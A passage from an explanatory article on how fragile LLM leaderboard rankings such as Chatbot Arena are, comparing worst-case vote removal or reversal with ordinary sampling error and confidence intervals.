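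Here all of A's votes are interchangeable, so the sum gets only the number of votes wrong. With many models, it can also select the wrong votes, as it selected the wrong points in the linear regressions of Huang, Burt and colleagues. Refitting after each removal solved the problem in those regressions, but Huang, Shen and colleagues did not refit this way for the leaderboards, because one confirmed reversal was enough to show that a ranking was fragile.

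The number of removals they report is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number needed. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a similar search on the same collections of votes. They also needed 92 removals on MT-bench, but five instead of two on Chatbot Arena and 179 instead of 18 on Webdev Arena. The two groups' different handling of ties may explain some of this, but a tenfold difference is a reason not to treat either count as an exact measure of robustness.

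Oyarhoseini and colleagues also reversed votes instead of removing them, which took only three changes on Chatbot Arena and 12 on Webdev Arena. Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. In the contest that A won 13 to 10, making B the winner takes two reversals, compared with four removals.

### Worst-case removal and sampling error

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary with a new random sample, which a search for the most damaging votes does not measure. If A and B were equally good and got different results on 23 questions, one model would lead by at least three questions 68% of the time. A result of 13 to 10 is therefore weak evidence that A is better, regardless of which questions we could remove. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) notes that comparisons of language models often lack the statistical power to tell whether a gap is real.

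The two kinds of uncertainty also change differently as the data grows. Let σ measure the noise per vote, so that the standard error of a gap is σ/√N for N votes. The 95% margin of error is then 1.96σ/√N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. Broderick and colleagues show that the largest change from removing a fixed share of the data does not shrink this way. For 1% of the data, it is about 0.027σ if the influence estimates follow a normal distribution.

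By these formulas, the two margins are equal at about 5,400 votes. With 57,477 votes, the ordinary margin is 0.008σ, so a gap of 0.02σ would be statistically significant, but removing the right 1% of votes could still reverse it. This can happen even when the statistical model is correct and the data has no outliers.

The reversal on Chatbot Arena, however, mostly reflects an ordinary near-tie. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times, and the leader changed 23 times. If votes are independent, removing 1% at random typically moves a gap by only about a tenth of its standard error. For the leader to change so often, the original gap must have been less than a tenth of a standard error, far too small to show which model was better.

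On every other dataset, the leader stayed first after each of the 100 random removals. This is only weak evidence of stability, because a leader ahead by just 0.3 standard errors would usually stay first too. Resampling all the votes, as a bootstrap confidence interval does, is a much stronger test of whether new voters would produce the same leader.

Standard errors usually assume that the votes are independent draws from the population of interest. But on a public website, one person may vote many times, and voters may differ from the people who will use the model. The worst-case search doesn't need this assumption, but it gives no probability that the votes it selects would be missing or wrong. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues made up to 30 random changes to the votes, the overall ranking hardly moved.

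They also combined the two approaches by looking for changes that would put a model significantly above the one ranked just ahead of it. The lower end of the rising model's 95% confidence interval had to exceed the upper end of the other's. This took 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order, but on several datasets it still took no more than 5% of the votes.
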